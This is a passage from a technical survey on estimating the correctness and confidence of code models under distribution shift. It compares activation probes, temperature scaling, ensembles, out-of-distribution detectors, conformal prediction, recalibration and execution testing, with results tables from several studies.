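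Campos and colleagues also trained predictors on one of these two benchmarks and tested them on the other. BigCodeBench was harder for every predictor, so the fair comparison for a transferred predictor is a probe trained on the benchmark used for the test.

| Model and test benchmark | Probability of "yes" | Probe trained on the same benchmark | Probe trained on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
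| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

A probe trained on the other benchmark was about as good as the probability of "yes" in one case and worse in the other three. Someone with no labelled examples from the new setting would usually have done better without the probe.

### Recognizing hard problems

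A predictor can have a high AUROC without being able to tell a right solution from a wrong one to the same problem. Suppose a model writes ten solutions to an easy problem, nine of them right, and ten to a hard problem, one of them right. A predictor scores every solution to the easy problem 0.9 and every solution to the hard one 0.1. Its AUROC over all 20 solutions is 0.90. Within each problem it is 0.5, because all ten scores are the same.

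The result was similar for Qwen3-Coder. In a separate comparison, Campos and colleagues trained one probe on activations from when the model judged a finished solution, and another on activations from just before it began to write, when information about the problem was available but not the solution. In the table, "within problems" means that the AUROC compares only solutions to the same problem.

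| Probe | Qwen3-Coder, all solutions | Qwen3-Coder, within problems | gpt-oss, all solutions | gpt-oss, within problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a solution, same language | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.851 | 0.772 |
| Problem only, same language | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| Judging a solution, new language | 0.779 | 0.540 | 0.704 | 0.609 |
| Problem only, new language | 0.755 | 0.531 | 0.669 | 0.478 |

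For Qwen3-Coder, giving the probe the solution added nothing to its overall score in the language it was trained on. The probe had mostly learned which problems the model tends to get wrong. With gpt-oss, the probe learned to tell solutions apart, but it lost most of that ability in a new language.

Such a score can still help someone decide which problems need testing, but it is much less useful for choosing among several solutions to one problem.

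Agreement between samples can be measured without labels, but it did not reliably identify hard problems in tests by Campos and colleagues. They measured it with EigenScore, which calculates how widely the activations for different solutions are spread, and counted a problem as solved if at least half of its solutions passed. On LiveCodeBench, EigenScore predicted which problems Qwen3-Coder would solve with an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing, compared with 0.88 for the average probability of "yes". On BigCodeBench, the two measures scored 0.66 and 0.67. Solutions can evidently agree because the model makes the same mistake in most of them.

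### Finding the activations that control the answer

An ordinary probe may rely on any pattern in the activations that correlates with correct code in its training language, including a spurious one. Campos and colleagues tried to avoid this by finding the part of the activations that determines the model's "yes" or "no". They adapted the idea from earlier work on natural-language questions, where it had made predictions more robust.

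The method takes activations from two solutions, a base *b* and a source *s*, and copies part of the source's activations into the base's:

$$h'=h_b+RR^{\top}(h_s-h_b).$$

The columns of *R* define the directions to copy. For example, suppose the activations are (1, 4, 2) for the base and (−3, 5, 0) for the source, and *R* picks out only the first number. Copying it gives (−3, 4, 2), and the model continues its calculation from these activations. If its answer for the base changes to the one it gave for the source, the copied part controls the answer.

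The researchers trained *R*, using only solutions that the model had judged correctly, until copying the values along six directions from one solution to another usually transferred the model's answer. They then tried two predictors. One copies the six values from a new solution into 16 fixed base solutions and measures how consistently the model then gives them the same answer as the new solution. The other, called a value probe, is an ordinary classifier that receives only those six values.

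The method is designed to predict whether the model's verdict on a program is correct, rather than whether the program itself is correct. If a model answers "no" about a faulty program, its verdict is correct. This table shows AUROC for verdicts.

| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the model's answer | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
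| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Copying into 16 bases | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| Value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

The method helped with Qwen3-Coder. In a new language, the model's ordinary probe lost three times as much as the value probe. The value probe did as well as copying and needed no extra runs of the model. Using only six numbers was not enough by itself, since probes on six random directions scored between 0.48 and 0.61 in new languages. Most of the gain came from recognizing problems that the model judges poorly. Within a problem, every trained predictor had an AUROC of about 0.62.

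For gpt-oss, neither version was significantly better than the best ordinary method. In some layers, copying the six values transferred the answer more than 90% of the time, so those values controlled what the model answered. But a value probe on them predicted whether the verdict was right no better than a probe on random directions.

The advantage also disappeared in predicting whether the program itself was correct. The probes did even worse on a new benchmark. After training on LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder's value probe had an AUROC of 0.485 for verdicts on BigCodeBench and the ordinary probe had 0.480, both slightly worse than guessing. The probability the model assigned to its answer had an AUROC of 0.552.

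## Detecting unfamiliar code and correcting confidence

On a new benchmark, probes trained on a language model's activations often did worse than the model's own output probabilities. Developers can rescale those probabilities, which takes much less data than training a probe.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant *T*, the temperature, before the softmax:

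$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_r e^{z_r/T}}.$$

Scores of 4, 1 and 0 normally give the top answer a probability of 93.6%. A temperature of 2 halves the scores to 2, 0.5 and 0, which lowers that probability to 73.6% but doesn't change the top answer. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on labelled examples kept out of training.

A temperature that suits those examples can be wrong for other files. Suppose that on familiar files, a detector's scores for "malicious" and "benign" always differ by 3, which gives a confidence of 95%, but the detector is right only 82% of the time. A temperature of 2 cuts the gap to 1.5 and the confidence to 82%. On files from a new toolchain, the original gap is 2.5 and accuracy is 60%. The same temperature gives a confidence of 78%, 18 points too high. The right temperature for these files would be 6.2, but it can't be calculated from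 the familiar files.

Tests under shift support this. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, a temperature fitted on clean images barely changed the expected calibration error (ECE) on cloudy ones, which went from 0.400 to 0.403. When the Android malware detector was tested on a held-out type of malware, temperature scaling made the log loss slightly worse.

Temperature scaling also can't help choose which of a two-class detector's answers to pass to an analyst, because it never changes their order by confidence. If the two classes' scores differ by *g*, confidence is 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*g*/*T*</sup>), which rises with *g* at any temperature *T*. With more classes, the order can change. Suppose one answer leads nine rivals by 5 each, and another leads one rival by 2 and the other eight by 20. Their confidences are 94% and 88% at a temperature of 1, but 58% and 73%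 at a temperature of 2.

### Ensembles and dropout

To make an ensemble, developers train several copies of a model from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. If five copies give a file malware probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.24, the ensemble gives it 0.70. Dropout takes less compute because it uses only one network, running it several times with random units switched off and averaging the results.

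Both methods lower confidence only where the copies or runs disagree. Copies trained on the same files may all learn the same spurious feature and then give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

*Prediction Accuracy & Reliability* (2024) summarizes earlier image experiments in which ensembles of five models performed best under distribution shift, while corrections fitted after training failed even when the shift was mild. On the cloudy satellite images, ensembles helped only partly. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) cites a finding that an ensemble can be underconfident even when each model in it is calibrated, which is a reason to fit one temperature to the whole ensemble.

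*Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift* (Li, Chen and Yang, 2021) tested dropout and four other methods on source code, but not ensembles. It used seven Java projects and two tasks, predicting a method's name from its body and filling in missing code. Moving from versions released in 2013 to versions from 2021 lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, probably because most files in a project hardly change. Moving to another author lowered it by up to 22 points, and moving to another project by up to 27.

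The table shows AUROC for models trained on Hibernate, a database library. The first two columns measure how well each method separates right answers from wrong ones within Hibernate. The last two measure how well it separates Hibernate code from code in a new project, Hadoop, a system for processing large datasets. Dissector checks whether a network's layers agree, and mMutate checks whether small changes to its weights alter the answer.

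| Method | Naming, right or wrong | Completion, right or wrong | Naming, old or new project | Completion, old or new project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Dropout | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Dissector | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| mMutate | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

Dropout was among the best methods for naming but no better than guessing for completion, because the completion model was very shallow and was trained without dropout. Temperature scaling ruined the ranking for naming, a task with many labels, by pushing almost all the confidence scores close to zero.

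As accuracy fell under shift, all five methods got worse at identifying errors. The methods separated old code from new better when the shift was larger, so Li and colleagues conclude that the methods are sensitive to shift. But the AUROC for separating old code from new was never above 0.68.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs flags code that doesn't resemble the training data, without changing the model's confidence. CADE and Transcendent do this for malware, although AURORA found that rankings of code by unfamiliarity usually get worse over time.

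*CodeS* tested how much different distribution shifts reduce accuracy and whether detectors can identify them. The task was to determine which contest problem a program solves. The table compares a small convolutional network (CNN) with the pretrained CodeBERT. Each cell shows accuracy on familiar programs, then on programs with unusual tokens or syntax trees.

| Dataset | CNN, tokens | CodeBERT, tokens | CNN, syntax | CodeBERT, syntax |
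|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, 75 problems | 97.5% → 61.0% | 98.5% → 96.9% | 97.0% → 71.2% | 99.5% → 87.0% |
| Java, 250 problems | 89.0% → 65.9% | 96.9% → 89.3% | 86.7% → 75.9% | 97.4% → 88.6% |
| Python, 800 problems | 79.3% → 53.8% | 97.4% → 89.9% | 77.9% → 77.8% | 96.2% → 97.8% |

The paper concludes that token shift reduces accuracy most. That is clearly true of the CNN, but unusual syntax reduced CodeBERT's accuracy more on two of the three datasets. Code from programmers not seen in training lowered the CNN's accuracy by up to 10 points and had almost no effect on CodeBERT's.

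The researchers then tested the CNN on programs written for problems missing from its list of labels, so every answer was wrong. They compared four ways of separating these programs from familiar ones. The simplest, the model's own softmax confidence, did best, with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.91. Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the centre of each class, scored 0.53 to 0.71. Outlier Exposure, which trains the network on examples of unfamiliar data, scored 0.50 to 0.61. The results for ODIN, a modified softmax score, are hard to trust because it reached 0.63 on one random split of the data, where there was no shift to detect.

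COOD is a more recent detector, designed for code that comes with comments. In *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yan, Duong and colleagues (2025) trained it to give a comment and its code similar vectors. COOD treats a pair with low similarity as unfamiliar. With Python functions from GitHub as the familiar data, AUROC varied widely depending on what was unusual about the pair.

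| Unusual pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Comments attached to the wrong code | 0.999 |
| Questions and answers from Stack Overflow | 0.866 |
| Comments with shuffled words | 0.728 |
| Code that uses the wrong variable | 0.492 |

Even for the Stack Overflow pairs, a threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar pairs also accepted 48% of the unfamiliar ones. COOD did not detect bugs, which are often what an analyst wants to find.

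A second version, COOD+, also trains on a few examples of each kind of unusual code, 4% of the training data in total, and Yan and colleagues report that it detects all four kinds. When they made 15% of a test set unusual, a code-search model's score fell by about 5%, and filtering with their detectors recovered the loss. But COOD+ trained on the same kinds of unusual code it was tested on, so the result is weak evidence that it would detect a kind nobody anticipated. The method also compares code with its comments, which a stripped binary doesn't have.

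### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose there are *n* labelled variables that a type predictor didn't train on. The method scores each variable as one minus the probability the predictor gave to its true type. For 90% coverage, it sorts these scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.

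With 19 variables, the cut-off is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the predictor should list every type with a probability of at least 0.3. For the array elements in `sum_array`, it might give `int` 0.55 and `unsigned int` 0.35, and list both. If *C*(*x*) is the set and *ε* the allowed error rate, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

This holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one, but only on average. The sets might contain the right answer 99% of the time for common types and 40% for rare ones.

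The guarantee assumes that the labelled variables and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. A new compiler breaks this assumption. If it raises the true type's score above 0.7 for 40% of variables, the sets will contain the right type only 60% of the time, although the tool's stated coverage is still 90%.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the guarantee when only the distribution of inputs changes. Their method gives each labelled example a weight equal to the density ratio,

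$$w(x)=\frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

and the new input takes part in the weighting too. For example, 90 of 100 labelled variables might come from GCC and 10 from Clang, while the new collection is 10% GCC and 90% Clang. If nothing else differs, each GCC variable gets a weight of 1/9 and each Clang variable a weight of 9. The cut-off then depends mostly on ten variables, and the 100 weighted examples are about as informative as 12 unweighted ones.

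If the labelled data contains no Clang code, the ratio is infinite and reweighting is impossible. The guarantee also requires the exact ratios. For real binaries someone would have to estimate them, such as by training a classifier to tell the old collection from the new one, and the coverage would then be only approximate. The method fails under concept shift, because reweighting old files doesn't update their labels.

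### Recalibrating on the new code

The most direct remedy is to label some of the new code and refit the correction. In the toolchain example above, confidence was 78% and accuracy 60%. An analyst who labelled 100 of the new files would usually find that the model got between 50 and 70 right, so the corrected confidence would be within about 10 points of the true accuracy. With 25 labels the margin would be about 20 points, no better than the original 18-point error.

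Labels are scarce for unknown binaries. Someone who can identify a binary's compiler could build open-source programs with it and take labels from their debug information. These programs would match the binary's toolchain but not its project. For malware, an analyst usually has to label each file by hand.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) calibrates a language model's confidence without labels. The method asks the model each question twice and records only whether the two answers agree. Over many questions with similar confidence, the share of agreeing pairs estimates how often the model repeats its answer. The method then fits a rising step function that converts the original confidence into this rate. After that, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

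Their guarantee covers agreement, not correctness. If *C* is the corrected confidence, *S* the chance that a second answer agrees and *Z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\big|E[Z\mid C]-C\big|\le\big|E[S\mid C]-C\big|+\big|E[Z-S\mid C]\big|.$$

More unlabelled questions reduce the first term on the right but don't affect the second, which is large when the model keeps repeating the same mistake. Calibration improved substantially on mathematics and general questions, but Zollo and colleagues didn't test code. Two programs seldom match word for word, so the method would need some way to decide whether they count as the same answer.

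### Training for calibration

Developers can instead reward calibration during training. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) had language models state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The reward for the second statement is 1 − (*p* − *c*)², where *p* is the stated confidence and *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 70% of the time gets the highest average reward by stating 70%. The reward for the first statement compares *p* with the share of several attempts that succeed.

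On mathematics problems, this cut the ECE of a 7-billion-parameter model by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single confidence score. It also had the best ECE and Brier score on two of three unfamiliar question sets. That is encouraging, but the sets covered science and general knowledge, not programs.

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposed requiring calibration in each of several domains separately. Suppose a malware detector gives many files a 0.9 probability of being malicious, and 85% of those built with GCC and 95% of those built with Microsoft's compiler are malicious. If half the files come from each compiler, the detector looks perfectly calibrated overall. The difference between compilers suggests that it relies on a feature whose relationship to malware depends on the compiler.

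In a simple setting with normally distributed features, a linear classifier that is calibrated in every training domain provably gives every spurious feature a weight of zero. It also stays calibrated in new domains of the same kind. The proof assumes that the training domains differ enough from each other and that there are more than twice as many of them as spurious features, so ten spurious features require at least 21 domains.

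The proof also assumes that every domain has the same share of positive cases, so it doesn't cover a change in how common malware is. The method can't reveal that a feature is unreliable if the feature behaves the same way in every training domain. If all the training compilers put padding between functions, a function detector could be calibrated for each of them and still fail when the padding is random.

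Developers can choose the model with the lowest average ECE across domains, adjust a model's probabilities to suit all the domains at once, or add a penalty for miscalibration during training. Wald and colleagues report better results on unseen domains in five datasets, none of them code. Compilers, projects and years would be natural domains for a test on binaries.

### Wider training data

Training a model on more toolchains and projects leaves less code unfamiliar to it. *ASSEMBLAGE* (Liu, Saul and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that automatically downloads open-source projects and compiles them with many settings. The system produced about 890,000 Windows binaries and 428,000 Linux binaries.

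The researchers used these to test a graph network that matches functions. With several build settings varying at once, the network did much better when it was trained on the same platform it was tested on. Its AUROC on Windows code was 0.86 after training on Windows and 0.61 after training on Linux. On Linux code, its AUROC was 0.87 after training on Linux and 0.54 after training on Windows.

Further training wasn't always enough. jTrans, the matching transformer, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.83 after further training on Assemblage's Linux programs, but only 0.52 after further training on its Windows programs. The researchers couldn't repeat its first training stage on Windows code, which may explain some of the difference. Assemblage also contains only projects that compile without help. About 30% of attempts succeeded on Windows and 7% on Linux, and many of the Windows programs are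 student projects or basic utilities.

Its successor, *ASSEMBLAGE-DEEPHISTORY* (Liu, Fleischmann and colleagues, 2026), adds the history of each project. It contains 73,610 binaries from 248 projects, covering several compilers, two operating systems and often several years of releases. It also labels 329 known vulnerabilities.

One experiment tested whether instructions for finding a flaw work on other builds. A language model wrote the instructions from the flaw's public description and its patch, and an agent running Qwen 3.6 followed them in a stripped binary. With instructions from the four strongest models, the agent ranked the right function first for 72% to 83% of flaws on the original build. On other builds, that rate fell by 12 to 15 percentage points. Without instructions, the agent ranked the right function first for 3% of flaws on the original build.

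Switching to a different release of the software caused more trouble than switching to a different operating system, even though decompiled code differed most between operating systems. A training collection that varied only the toolchain would therefore miss the important differences between releases. DeepHistory covers only x86 processors and has no obfuscated code. Neither project measured whether more varied training data makes confidence more accurate.

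### Compiling and running the answer

People can check the code a model writes by compiling and running it, without needing a confidence score. Compiling catches invalid syntax and missing definitions, and running catches wrong results on the inputs tested. If a decompiled function is wrong on 30% of random inputs, ten random tests have a 97% chance of exposing it. If it is wrong on 1%, the chance is about 10%. Tests that aren't random can do worse. For example, all ten tests supplied for `decode6` missed the faulty part.

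Running code doesn't check whether its names are accurate. A function can pass every test even if an array index in it is named `hash_val`. Running code also can't directly check an estimated probability that a file is malicious.

An analyst without the source can sometimes run the binary's version of a function and the model's on the same inputs, using the binary as the reference. This requires isolating the function and recreating the memory and parameters it expects, which the analyst may know only from the model's guesses.

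Malware makes this harder still. The analyst has to run it on an isolated machine, and some malware behaves harmlessly when it detects one. Other malware waits for commands from a server that may no longer exist. Matching behaviour in such a run provides little evidence about the parts that never ran.

Testing is slow, so Campos and colleagues suggest using quick confidence signals to decide which answers to test, not to replace testing. Asking the model whether a program works isn't a good substitute for testing either. They averaged the share of working programs that a model accepted and the share of faulty programs that it rejected. This average was between 57% and 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

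| Method | What it needs | What it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | A few labelled familiar examples | Little beyond familiar data |
| Ensembles and dropout | Several trained copies, or several runs of a suitable network | Some shift, if the copies or runs disagree on unfamiliar code |
| Detectors of unfamiliar inputs | Familiar data, sometimes with examples of unfamiliar code | Changes that make code look different, but not subtle bugs |
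| Conformal prediction | Labelled examples exchangeable with the new code | A badly calibrated model, but not shift |
| Reweighted conformal prediction | Exact density ratios and some old examples like the new ones | Covariate shift |
| Recalibration with labels | Perhaps 100 labelled examples of the new code | The shift those examples represent |
| Recalibration by agreement | Unlabelled new questions and a way to compare answers | Shift, if agreement still tracks correctness |
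| Calibration across domains | Labelled data from many different domains | Spurious features that vary between those domains |
| Wider training data | Source code that compiles automatically | The toolchains, projects and versions it includes |
| Compiling and running | A working environment and tests or a reference program | Any shift, for behaviour that the tests reach |
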